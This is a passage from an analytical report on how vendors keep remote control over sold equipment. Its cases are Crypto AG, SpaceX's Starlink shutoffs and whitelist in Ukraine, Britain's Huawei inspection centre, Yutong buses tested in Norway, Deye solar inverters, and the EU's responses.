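The case shows that a government can secretly own a technology company, hide this from most of its staff and continue despite repeated accusations. A sincere denial from a vendor's engineers is therefore weak evidence that its products are safe, and so is a failed search for a backdoor. But the precedent is not evidence against any other company, so China's accusation against Nvidia's H20 would still need evidence from the chip itself. Nvidia is publicly traded, which makes secret ownership much less plausible, though a government can pressure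 a company it does not own.

Weak ciphers have become harder to hide from buyers. By the late 1980s the NSA was finding it difficult to design ones that would survive academic scrutiny. Modern standards such as AES, a cipher used worldwide, are public, so a buyer can give a device a known key and message and check that its output matches the standard. This test would catch a secretly altered cipher, but not a device that chose predictable keys. No such test exists for the firmware of Nvidia's AI chips, because the company has not published a full description of what the firmware should do.

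The GPDel concluded that the Swiss government should rely on encryption suppliers that develop and build their equipment in Switzerland and are demonstrably Swiss-owned. Neither condition is enough to ensure that the equipment is secure. Crypto AG built its machines in Switzerland, and the police could not find out who owned it. Another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold insecure devices to Swiss federal agencies, including the intelligence services, and to the bank UBS, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The committee also recommended that the state keep enough experts of its own to test what it buys, and this has worked better. Swiss specialists found and repaired weaknesses in several types of machine, and every check confirmed that the machines Crypto AG had sold to the Swiss authorities were sound.

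## Starlink terminals in Ukraine: a vendor that can switch off what it sold

SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink satellite internet service, has power over its customers mainly because it can stop their terminals from working. Crypto AG's owners could read their customers' messages but could not stop the machines. SpaceX has used its power against both armies in Ukraine. Some of those decisions are well documented, but officials and the company still give conflicting accounts of others.

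### Why a terminal cannot work alone

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna with a small computer that aims a radio beam at satellites passing a few hundred kilometres overhead. The satellites relay its traffic to ground stations connected to the internet. The customer buys the terminal, but SpaceX owns the satellites and runs the software that assigns one to each terminal.

The network must identify each terminal before carrying its traffic, using an electronic identity linked to a customer's account. It also needs the terminal's position so that a satellite can point its beam at the right patch of ground, and a series of positions gives the terminal's speed. SpaceX can therefore make a terminal useless by refusing it service based on its identity, location or speed, without sending a shutdown command or changing the firmware.

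A Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX's service, so its owner cannot guard against a shutoff by disconnecting it. An AI chip can calculate without its maker, so an owner who distrusts the maker can take it offline. Chips designed to need permits would be dependent in the same way as the terminals.

SpaceX's control over the terminals works as a kill switch. It is not a backdoor, because buyers know that a terminal needs the company's satellites. SpaceX can also observe its customers, since a map of active terminals near the front would show where many Ukrainian units are. An army can encrypt its messages before they reach the terminal, but it cannot hide the terminal's position from the network.

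### The coverage decisions of 2022

SpaceX began serving Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army soon relied on Starlink for drones, artillery and command. On 29 August, Ukraine launched a counteroffensive to retake the Kherson region, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*. In September, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, told a senior engineer at the company's California offices to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson, according to three people familiar with the command who spoke to Reuters. Deccan Herald published the July 2025 Reuters story as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025).

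Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to Brovko's summary of the Reuters report for the Ukrainian outlet Babel. Surveillance drones lost their connection, as did long-range artillery units that used it for aiming, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). Ukrainian forces failed to encircle the Russians in the town of Beryslav, and the shutdown may have let Russian troops escape. Ukraine still retook Beryslav and Kherson, as RBC-Ukraine points out, and by 11 November it held the whole of the region west of the Dnipro river.

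The Reuters report relied on anonymous sources, and SpaceX disputed its accuracy. But Musk himself said in September 2023 that he had refused an emergency request to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, because it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Refusing to extend coverage is less drastic than cutting off troops who are already using it, but in both cases a company executive decided where a foreign army could use Starlink.

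There is no sign that Washington ordered either decision. The Pentagon did not announce a contract for Starlink in Ukraine until 2023. A government buyer could try to write guarantees of service into a contract. Ukraine's army evidently had no such guarantees in 2022.

### How Russian forces got terminals

SpaceX does not offer Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops used it, as Ukraine's military intelligence said publicly in February 2024. In July 2026, Musk attributed this to smuggling, according to UNN's *Маск объяснил, как россияне могли получить Starlink для войны против Украины* (2026). That explanation suits SpaceX because it blames traders, but it is plausible. Terminals are small consumer products sold in many countries, and a smuggler needs only someone elsewhere to buy one and keep paying the subscription.

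SpaceX could not use location alone to block the Russians without also cutting off Ukrainians. Ukrainian and Russian soldiers were often a few kilometres apart, and Ukrainian drones also flew over occupied land, so cutting off every terminal there would have disabled those drones too. SpaceX also needed to know which terminals the Russians were using.

The problem became more urgent when Russia put terminals on drones. Interfax-Ukraine explains that a drone with a satellite link can fly low, resist jamming and be steered in real time from far away. In late 2025 Rubikon, a special unit of the Russian defence ministry, began using video-guided drones to hit moving vehicles on the highway between Pokrovsk and Dnipro, a main Ukrainian supply route, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, reports that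 Russia intensified its attacks on Ukrainian supply lines in January 2026, mainly because Russian developers had begun fitting Starlink to drones at scale.

### From open service to an approved list

On 25 January 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia might be using Starlink on its long-range Shahed attack drones. SpaceX and the Ukrainian government then acted in two steps. The first, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), was a speed limit that cut the connection above 75–90 km/h. Most attack drones fly faster than that, so the limit would disconnect them but not the stationary terminals used by soldiers in trenches.

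The second step was a whitelist of approved terminals. Ukraine's cabinet resolved that only authorised terminals may operate in the country, and the defence ministry carried this out with SpaceX, according to the ministry's *Countering russian drones*. Civilians could register in one visit to a public service centre. Military units had a separate secure channel, as UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals* reports, presumably because a list of army terminals would be valuable to Russia. Ukraine sent the whitelist to SpaceX, which refused service to terminals not on it.

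The Institute for the Study of War dates the blocking of Russian users to 1 February, while OSW (2026), a Polish state-funded research centre, says that on 5 February SpaceX cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine. They are probably describing two steps of the same cut-off. Musk said on 1 February that SpaceX had stopped Russia's unauthorised use, according to *Starlink registration*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.net, but the list of registered terminals had not yet taken full effect.

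SpaceX had been able to block individual terminals all along, but Russian troops kept using Starlink for about two years after Ukraine complained publicly. They then lost most of their access within 11 days of Beskrestnov's warning. Before February, a terminal with a paid-up account worked in Ukraine unless someone identified it as Russian. The main change was to require Ukraine's approval for each terminal, which cut off smuggled ones without anyone having to find them.

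The new rule also cut off some of Ukraine's own soldiers. Many units used terminals that volunteers or soldiers had bought, and users who had not promptly submitted theirs for the list had problems, Beskrestnov said in remarks published by UNN. At first officials updated the list once a day, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence asked users to allow up to 48 hours, a delay that could endanger a unit at the front.

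Russian forces might still get around the list by capturing a registered terminal and using it until Ukraine reports it missing, or by paying someone in Ukraine to register one. Each method yields a few terminals at a time and depends on Ukraine not noticing, so supplying an army this way would be much harder than buying terminals in bulk abroad.

### What each side reported at the front

Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian official, called the effect "a catastrophe" for Russia, saying that all its control of troops had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. A source in Ukraine's General Staff more cautiously described operational problems and fewer assaults along parts of the front, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026).

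Russian accounts support the claim of mass disconnections but not the claim of a general collapse. Russian troops complained that the loss would hamper coordination, and Russian military bloggers confirmed the disruption. OSW's report of 10 February says that Russian communications got worse, but also that Russian forces took more of Kostiantynivka and partly regained the initiative in Kupiansk. Those gains would have been very difficult if the army had lost all control of its troops.

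The effect on drones is easier to believe, because a drone steered over Starlink cannot be steered without the link. The Institute for the Study of War judged in February that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines. The block did not end Russia's drone campaign, which also guides drones by other means. In mid-November Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that Russia had launched more than 2,300 drones in a week.

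The scheme was far more effective than any location check on AI chips is likely to be. A terminal stops working as soon as SpaceX refuses it service, whereas a smuggled chip can keep working offline. SpaceX also had a local partner with a strong motive to compile an accurate list, and Malaysia or Singapore would have much less reason to compile one for American chips.

### Who slowed Ukraine's drones in October 2026

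The February speed limit was aimed at Russia, but it also applied to ordinary approved terminals as a precaution. According to Meduza, Ukraine's military drones could keep flying fast because their terminals had access to the protocols of Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, which uses the same satellites. Ukraine did not control this exemption.

On 14 October Ukrainian drones began losing their connections in flight. Meduza reports that the speed limit on their Starlink terminals was about 160 km/h at first, fell to 60–80 km/h the next day, and then rose again. SpaceX applied the restrictions to particular accounts without warning, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Soldiers with stationary terminals could still communicate, but strike missions failed and interceptor drones struggled to catch Shaheds, which usually fly at about 180 km/h. A vendor can therefore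 use a speed limit to disable one military use of its hardware while leaving others working.

Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House. They said Defense Department leaders had received a message that service for Ukraine's military needed to be slowed, according to the Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official denied that President Trump had made any such request but did not rule out that someone else in the administration had. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).

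Musk gave two explanations for the slowdown. On 15 October he said the US government owns and controls Starshield systems, so the military or the president decides on any limits. Ten days later, after full speed had returned, he wrote "We simply enforced our terms" and said SpaceX had closed a gap that Ukrainian troops had used for drone strikes (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). *Elon Musk Ordered Starshield Slowdown That Ukraine Says Hampered Defense* (Prior, 2026) gives a similar account, in which Musk gave the order himself.

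The evidence favours a White House order. Three officials described one, a senior Ukrainian official said Washington had told Kyiv the same thing, and Musk's first statement is consistent with it. His second statement could also be partly true, because SpaceX may have used its terms of service to justify something the White House wanted. A technical fault is the least likely explanation, since faults do not usually affect only certain accounts and impose a speed limit on them. A real fault did disrupt Ukrainian drone links along the front in July 2025, and Musk apologised for the outage. A drone pilot who loses the signal cannot tell at first whether a fault or an order caused it.

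Nobody with access to the records has publicly settled the question. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the disruptions. He declined, calling it a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). One of the nine, Jeanne Shaheen, objected that the administration and SpaceX had given conflicting accounts.

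The inspector general's answer shows that American power over Starshield comes from buying the service. The Pentagon is its biggest customer and has spent billions of dollars on Starlink and Starshield. Ukraine gets access to Starshield through its own contract with the US government, which ends in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). As the buyer, the US government could therefore restrict the service without a surveillance order or an export licence. Export rules also apply to American satellite equipment, but neither Musk nor the officials who spoke to Reuters cited them as the reason for the slowdown.

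The dispute resumed in November, when Zelenskyy said that interceptor drones were losing contact above 161 km/h along the front line and over occupied territory. SpaceX told Axios that it had made no change, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026). Both statements could be true if the October restoration never fully covered those areas. Zelenskyy said the restrictions appeared to come from SpaceX, although Secretary of State Marco Rubio had earlier assured him that Starshield was more under US government control, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine's energy defenses* (2026). Zelenskyy was still complaining of limits on 24 November, according to NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026).

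Kyiv has had to lobby both SpaceX and the US government because it can't be sure which of them decides where Starlink works. It has asked for American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. Zelenskyy has also asked Musk to reconsider SpaceX's policy of not operating there, PBS reports.

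Ukraine can stop a Starlink terminal from working anywhere in the country by leaving it off the approved list, whether its owner is a Russian soldier or a Ukrainian civilian. But Ukraine cannot guarantee service to the terminals it approves, because SpaceX can still slow them or cut them off.

### Governments that want their own networks

Other armed forces have taken the October slowdown as a warning. *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reports that Musk's limits have sent militaries looking for alternatives. European governments were already worried about this dependence, and in December 2024 the European Union signed a contract for IRIS², a network of about 290 satellites that it planned to have in service around 2030. In 2023, Taiwan's largest telecom company signed up with OneWeb, a European-owned competitor of Starlink,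 as a backup in case its undersea cables failed. Taiwan would still depend on a foreign vendor, though not on Musk.

Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet, partly for the command vehicles of its Iskander missiles, according to Katola (2026), in *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off*. Ukraine has named 49 Russian and Belarusian firms involved in the project, 23 of which its allies have not sanctioned. Russia would have had less reason to pay for its own satellites if the approved list had been easy to evade.

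These plans show that governments take the risk of a shutdown seriously, but a new network takes years to build and Ukraine needs one now. Three weeks after the October slowdown, a senior Ukrainian diplomat said Kyiv was urgently seeking talks on a new Starshield contract.

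## Chinese-made network equipment, buses and solar inverters in Europe

European governments worried about Chinese suppliers long before they worried about SpaceX. Many European mobile networks use Huawei equipment, the Chinese company Yutong has become one of Europe's largest suppliers of electric buses, and most new solar installations use Chinese inverters. The manufacturers can access much of this equipment remotely after selling it, and China's intelligence law may oblige them to help the state. Investigators have documented poor engineering, working update channels and inverters that stopped during a commercial dispute. They have not published evidence that the Chinese government used any of this access, and much of the European debate is about whether to wait for such evidence before acting.

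### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 so that British specialists could examine the equipment it sold to British telephone companies. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products the staff examined, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. At the end of 2020 the centre had 39 permanent staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

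The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. Its audit for 2020 found only small lapses, such as the late delivery of six of the nine hardware items the centre had requested. That year the centre's staff wrote 24 reports on single products, five on whole systems as British operators had set them up, and one on software quality.

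Huawei gave the inspectors its source code, the text that programmers write. A compiler turns this text into a binary, the machine code that the equipment runs. The inspectors' findings apply to a real network only if its equipment runs a binary built from the code they read. Engineers call this match binary equivalence. To test for it, an inspector compiles the source code and compares the result with the software that Huawei ships. Some differences are harmless, such as those caused by a date stamp or another compiler version, but someone has to explain each one.

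For years Huawei could not reliably provide that match. In its 2019 report, quoted in Capacity Media's *Huawei's 2bn software programme not enough to ensure security, says UK*, the board warned that similar Huawei equipment in different places might not be equally secure. If inspectors found a flaw in one version of the software, they could not be sure that Huawei had fixed it in another. During 2020 Huawei supplied matching code for eight product builds and promised to do the same for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

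The board criticised the quality of Huawei's code. In 2019 it gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks, and it reported "no material progress" on the previous year's problems, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019). Its 2020 report described a flaw "of national significance", which Huawei repaired before anyone exploited it. Huawei's programmers had broken the company's own rules for secure coding, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*.

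Some faults took years to remove. Many of Huawei's circuit boards ran an old operating system from another company, which ended mainstream support for it in 2020. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the British operators had dealt with 17% of the affected boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter unresolved. Technicians often had to visit the equipment in person. Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, but the HCSEC Oversight Board still saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of its engineering.

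The NCSC said in 2019 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and blamed poor software engineering and security processes. Huawei (2019) overstated the report by presenting it as confirmation that its equipment had no backdoors. The NCSC had given its view only on the cause of the defects it knew about, and had not ruled out others. The finding was also less reassuring than Huawei suggested, because an intruder can use an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one. DW reported the board's warning that "a range of actors" could exploit the defects.

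The British government decided to remove Huawei after new American export controls threatened the company's supply of chips, not because of a discovery at Banbury. In January 2020 it still allowed operators to use Huawei's equipment under a special risk-management plan that included the centre's work. In May the United States tightened its controls on goods made abroad with American technology. The NCSC feared it could no longer give enough assurance about some products, presumably because Huawei would have to replace familiar components with ones the inspectors did not know. On 14 July the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The United States had also lobbied Britain to exclude the company, so the technical reason may not have been the only one.

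American sanctions also reduced the centre's output. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a new company that was not on the American blacklist, because that was the only way to keep it running.

Ten years of inspection produced no public evidence of a backdoor in Huawei's equipment. But Huawei's code was never good enough for the inspectors to be confident about what it might contain, even though they had far more access to it than any outsider has had to Nvidia's firmware.

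### Yutong buses in a Norwegian mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested two electric buses in the summer of 2025, a new Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter drove them into a mountain facility at Sandvika, west of Oslo, for a test it called "Lion Cage", according to Bus-News' *Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses*. The rock and shielding blocked radio signals, so engineers could study the buses' communications without outside interference (ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* describes the site).

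Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that Yutong has direct digital access to each bus for software updates and diagnostics. The connection runs over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and reaches the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter said Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop a bus or make it unusable, but did not say that anyone had done so, in the test or on the road.

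Ruter also found that the bus's cameras are not connected to the internet, so nobody can use them to watch passengers or streets from abroad.

The Dutch bus could not receive updates remotely, and a technician has to plug in a cable to change its software. But the two buses differed in age as well as origin, so a new European bus might have the same kind of connection as the Yutong. The test is good evidence that remote updating gives a maker power over a bus, but it does not show that Chinese buses are easier to access remotely than other new ones. *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests*, a report in the trade magazine Sustainable Bus, likewise linked the risk to remote updates in modern buses in general. Yutong differs from European makers in that it answers to the Chinese government.

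Yutong denied that its buses could be controlled remotely. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company keeps data from buses in the EU on Amazon servers in Frankfurt, and said it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval and only for comfort, display and diagnostic functions. EVMagz reported that Yutong also said nobody could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through the software connection.

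These statements do not fully address what Ruter found. Someone who cut a bus's power could stop it without touching the steering or brakes. Yutong promises to ask for approval, but Ruter was describing what the connection allows, whether or not Yutong asks. The two accounts do conflict over what the updates can reach. Ruter's is more convincing because its engineers examined the bus and Ruter had no obvious reason to find fault with vehicles it had just bought.

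Ruter's experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese platform for distributing software updates, whose clients included Yutong. The platform's operator has since fixed them. A flaw in such a platform might let a criminal or a third country's intelligence agency reach vehicles without any help from Yutong or the Chinese government.

The countermeasures were fairly simple. The bus's systems are not closely integrated, and its critical functions have only one connection to the outside world, so Ruter can isolate them by controlling that connection. It is developing firewalls to do this. It is also delaying signals sent to the buses so its engineers can inspect updates before they arrive, and it will set stricter security requirements for future purchases. Ruter warned that isolating critical functions will get harder as buses gain driver assistance and their systems become more integrated.

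About 850 Yutong buses run in Norway, according to EVMagz. In September 2026 Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, said it would tighten security because of the Norwegian test (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026, *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*). Many electric buses in Denmark have an internet connection that someone could use to disable them.

### The Deye inverters that stopped working

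A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. Most modern inverters connect to the internet so that owners can see their output and makers can fix faults. In November 2024, some American owners found their inverters had stopped and showed a message telling them to contact their dealer.

The Chinese company Deye had made the inverters. Sol-Ark sells Deye's hardware in the United States under its own name. In the electricians' forum thread *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, a contributor explained that Sol-Ark had exclusive American rights and that some people were importing cheaper Deye units without its permission. Deye had apparently disabled those "grey market" units. EG4 Electronics (2024), a rival seller, said in a joint statement with its partner Luxpowertek that messages on the inverters' screens referred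 to exclusivity agreements. Both companies stood to gain from the affair, but such messages are hard to explain unless the cause was commercial.

Deye, however, said that "a few inverters" had displayed a pop-up message, all of them in the United States, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected any device, according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported a wider shutdown in which inverters without an internet connection kept working. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions. It offered affected owners discounted replacements until the end of the year.

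Deye's denial could be literally true if its software automatically checked whether an inverter was in a permitted market, since no employee would then have had to send a command. The effect on owners would still have been that of a kill switch, because their inverters stopped after someone else had decided they should not run. If offline units really were unaffected, the connection to Deye played some part.

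heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that Deye has also changed inverters in Germany through an automatic firmware update, after which some small systems stopped feeding power into the grid. The update seems to have mainly affected owners who had not connected an external relay, a separate switch that disconnects the inverter. It went ahead even where owners had blocked a specific internet address in their firewall. Owners who want to refuse updates may therefore have to block every connection, which would also cut off monitoring.

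Neither episode involved a government, and the motive in the American one was to protect a distribution contract. Still, among these three kinds of equipment, the American episode is the clearest case of a maker apparently disabling hardware that customers had paid for.

### Undocumented radios in inverters and batteries

Electricity companies often put a firewall between their inverters and the manufacturer. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American energy officials were reassessing the risk from Chinese-made devices after undocumented communication equipment was found inside some inverters (republished by EMSNow as *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters*). If this equipment includes a radio with its own mobile connection, outside signals could bypass the firewall.

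The Reuters story relied on two unnamed people. One of them said that over the previous nine months investigators had also found undocumented devices, including mobile radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters could not establish how many inverters and batteries the officials had examined, so it is unclear from the story whether the devices were common or rare.

Specialists were sceptical of the Reuters article. Schneier's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025) called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. The solar trade press could not confirm it, according to pv magazine India's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025).

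An undocumented radio could have an innocent origin. Manufacturers often use the same circuit board in several products and leave parts on it that a particular model does not need. Poor documentation would also be consistent with the British reports on Huawei. But an unlisted radio is a problem even if nobody meant any harm, because owners cannot guard a connection they don't know about.

The officials would have to name the models, show the components and record what they transmit to settle the matter. The Norwegian bus test was much more informative because Ruter identified the bus, the SIM card and the systems it could reach. The US government has since restricted inverters without disclosing such details. S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) reports that, from 28 July 2026, it restricted all new models of foreign-made inverter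 unless the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Defense gives conditional approval. The rule covers inverters from every foreign country, so it is weak evidence about what officials found in Chinese ones.

### How much power a vendor could switch off

A few Chinese manufacturers have supplied inverters for more than 220 gigawatts (GW) of Europe's solar capacity, according to DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026). Christoph Podewils, secretary general of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, told DW that control over roughly 10 GW would be enough to cause major disruption. His organisation represents European manufacturers that compete with Chinese companies, so the estimate needs checking.

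The concern about losing 10 GW within seconds holds up fairly well, because that is more than three times the sudden loss that continental Europe's grid keeps enough fast reserve to cover. That reserve covers about 3 GW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

The 220 GW figure needs more adjustment, because it is the panels' maximum output and no single company controls all of it. The power that a vendor could remove at a given moment is:

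power lost = installed capacity × vendor's share × share it can reach × current output as a fraction of the maximum

Nobody has published reliable figures for the last three terms, so the values below are assumptions chosen to show how much the answer varies. Huawei and Sungrow dominate the market, so a share of one quarter is plausible for a leading maker.

| Situation | Vendor's share | Share it can reach | Current output | Power lost |
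|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny midday, all Chinese makers act together | 100% | 100% | 50% | 110 GW |
| Sunny midday, one leading maker | 25% | 100% | 50% | 27.5 GW |
| The same, with three quarters of its inverters out of reach | 25% | 25% | 50% | 6.9 GW |
| The same, on a dull winter day | 25% | 25% | 10% | 1.4 GW |

On a sunny day, a single large maker of solar inverters could probably shut off more power remotely than the grid's fast reserve covers, even if firewalls protected most of its inverters. At night it could shut off none. Grid operators could cope far more easily with a gradual reduction spread over a continent than with a sudden one concentrated in one country.

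These figures describe what a maker could do, and there is no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid. European inverters have similar functions. "All inverter companies, they do have something like a kill switch," Podewils said, and makers normally use it for safety or to stabilise the grid. A European inverter with a badly protected connection would also be open to hackers. Buying European inverters mainly changes which company and which government behind it can legitimately give commands.

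### Limiting access or excluding suppliers

A law Lithuania passed in November 2024 blocks remote access from China to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. In principle, owners can keep Chinese hardware if someone outside China manages it, although the rule gives them a reason to buy elsewhere. The threshold leaves out household systems, which are individually trivial, but a million homes with 10 kilowatts each would total 10 gigawatts.

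A local gateway applies the same idea at each site. All messages to and from an inverter or bus pass through a device that the owner controls, which lets readings out but holds commands and updates until someone approves them. Ruter is building this for its buses, and many electricity companies already have firewalls that do part of the job. Gateways work regardless of the maker's nationality and cost much less than new equipment. However, an undocumented radio would bypass them, so the Reuters report would be very important if true. The person approving an update also has to understand what it does, which homeowners could not do and British inspectors found hard even with Huawei's source code.

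The European Commission has started to exclude suppliers from countries it considers high-risk, beginning with projects that receive EU funds. Under guidance from April 2026, these projects may not use inverters from such suppliers, or the equivalent equipment for battery storage. An EU official listed China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as high-risk countries, according to The Star's *Brussels bans Chinese inverters from EU-funded power projects* (2026). The Commission needed no new law because the EU's financial rules already let it attach security conditions to EU funding (Euronews, 2026).

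Grid-connected projects already under development could keep their Chinese inverters if their sponsors notified the Commission by 1 May and submitted them for a decision before 1 November. Installations with no link to the EU grid have until 15 April 2027, with exceptions for cases such as delays of over a year, according to pv Europe. In September, Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported that the Commission had refused requests from investors and the renewable energy industry for more time.

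The funding rule still lets private buyers and national governments buy Chinese inverters with their own money, and existing ones may stay. An analyst at S&P Global estimated that the rule would affect around 20% of projects, mostly large ones. *Ban on high-risk PV inverters to impact 14% of EU solar demand* (2026) puts the effect at 14% of forecast demand up to 2030. The rule slows the growth of Europe's exposure but doesn't reduce the exposure from the 220 GW already installed. Only limits on access or an expensive replacement programme would do that.

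Stricter rules may follow. In October an expert group advised the Commission to restrict components and software from high-risk suppliers in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems, according to *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026).

The Commission proposed a broader measure on 20 January 2026, a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act. As first proposed, it would let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Signs of risk included a law that makes companies report software flaws to the authorities early and a lack of effective oversight by courts or elected bodies, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*. Suppliers linked to such a country would generally count as high-risk. A supplier could avoid that label only with clear evidence that the country could not exert undue influence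 over it. *The CSA2*, from the law firm CMS, predicts that few will pass this test.

Under the proposal, mobile operators would have to remove listed suppliers' components from the key parts of their networks within 36 months of the list's publication, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026). *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, lists milder measures in the proposal, such as vetting staff and buying from more than one supplier.

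The EU's institutions disagree on the deadline for removing risky suppliers. The European Parliament's text cut it to two years, while Spain wanted four, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026). Member states have proposed a flexible deadline that depends on the risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives (Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*).

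At the end of November the member states also reportedly dropped the power to designate countries, because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that the EU could still restrict individual companies and order operators to remove their equipment. A September draft on solar inverters had already moved toward restricting individual suppliers instead of countries, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026).

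| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania's limit on access | Remote control from China of installations above 100 kilowatts | Household systems and any harmful code already installed |
| Local gateway | Commands and updates that the owner has not approved | Undocumented radios and updates that nobody has understood |
| EU funding rule | New Chinese inverters in EU-funded projects | Other purchases and everything already installed |
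| Proposed removal from mobile networks | A listed supplier's access to key parts of the network | Access until the deadline, and suppliers not on the list |

### Whether the bans are protectionist

China mainly objects that the EU is punishing its companies for something nobody has shown them doing. The Chinese government said the EU acted "without any factual evidence" when it restricted funding (ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS*). At the World Trade Organization in June 2026, China called the "non-technical risks" in the EU's draft arbitrary and the measures discriminatory (the state-run Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting*, 2026). A Chinese trade body wants the EU to judge equipment by its performance, regardless of origin (Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules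 go beyond security needs*, 2026). Beijing applied a lower standard of evidence when it accused Nvidia's H20 of having a backdoor, but that does not make its objection wrong.

The restrictions may have an economic motive. European manufacturers lobby for them and will profit from them. The Commission told S&P Global that it wants to align EU funding with the bloc's "economic security objectives", a phrase that can cover supporting local industry as well as preventing blackouts. That year it also proposed a law to steer money towards European-made green technology.

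In PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026), Erika Langerova of the technical university in Prague called the funding rule "basic risk management, not protectionism". The rule's design partly supports her, because buyers may turn to American, Indian or Middle Eastern inverters, which a purely protectionist measure would also have discouraged.

The stronger reply to Beijing's demand for evidence is that, as with Nvidia's chips, testing a product today cannot show what the maker's next update will do. If Europe waits for proof of misuse, that proof may come in the form of a blackout. But the same argument applies to every foreign supplier of updatable equipment, so a European government that accepts it about Huawei has no principled reason to ignore it when the supplier is American.

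Critics of the funding rule have a better case when they argue that it is disproportionate. Jan Krčmář, who heads the Czech solar association, told S&P Global that his members understand the reason for the rule but object to "the how and when". Countries that rely heavily on EU funds and have few European suppliers will suffer most. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that the restrictions could cut forecast solar and storage installations in central and eastern Europe by at least 5% through 2030, according to Energy Global.

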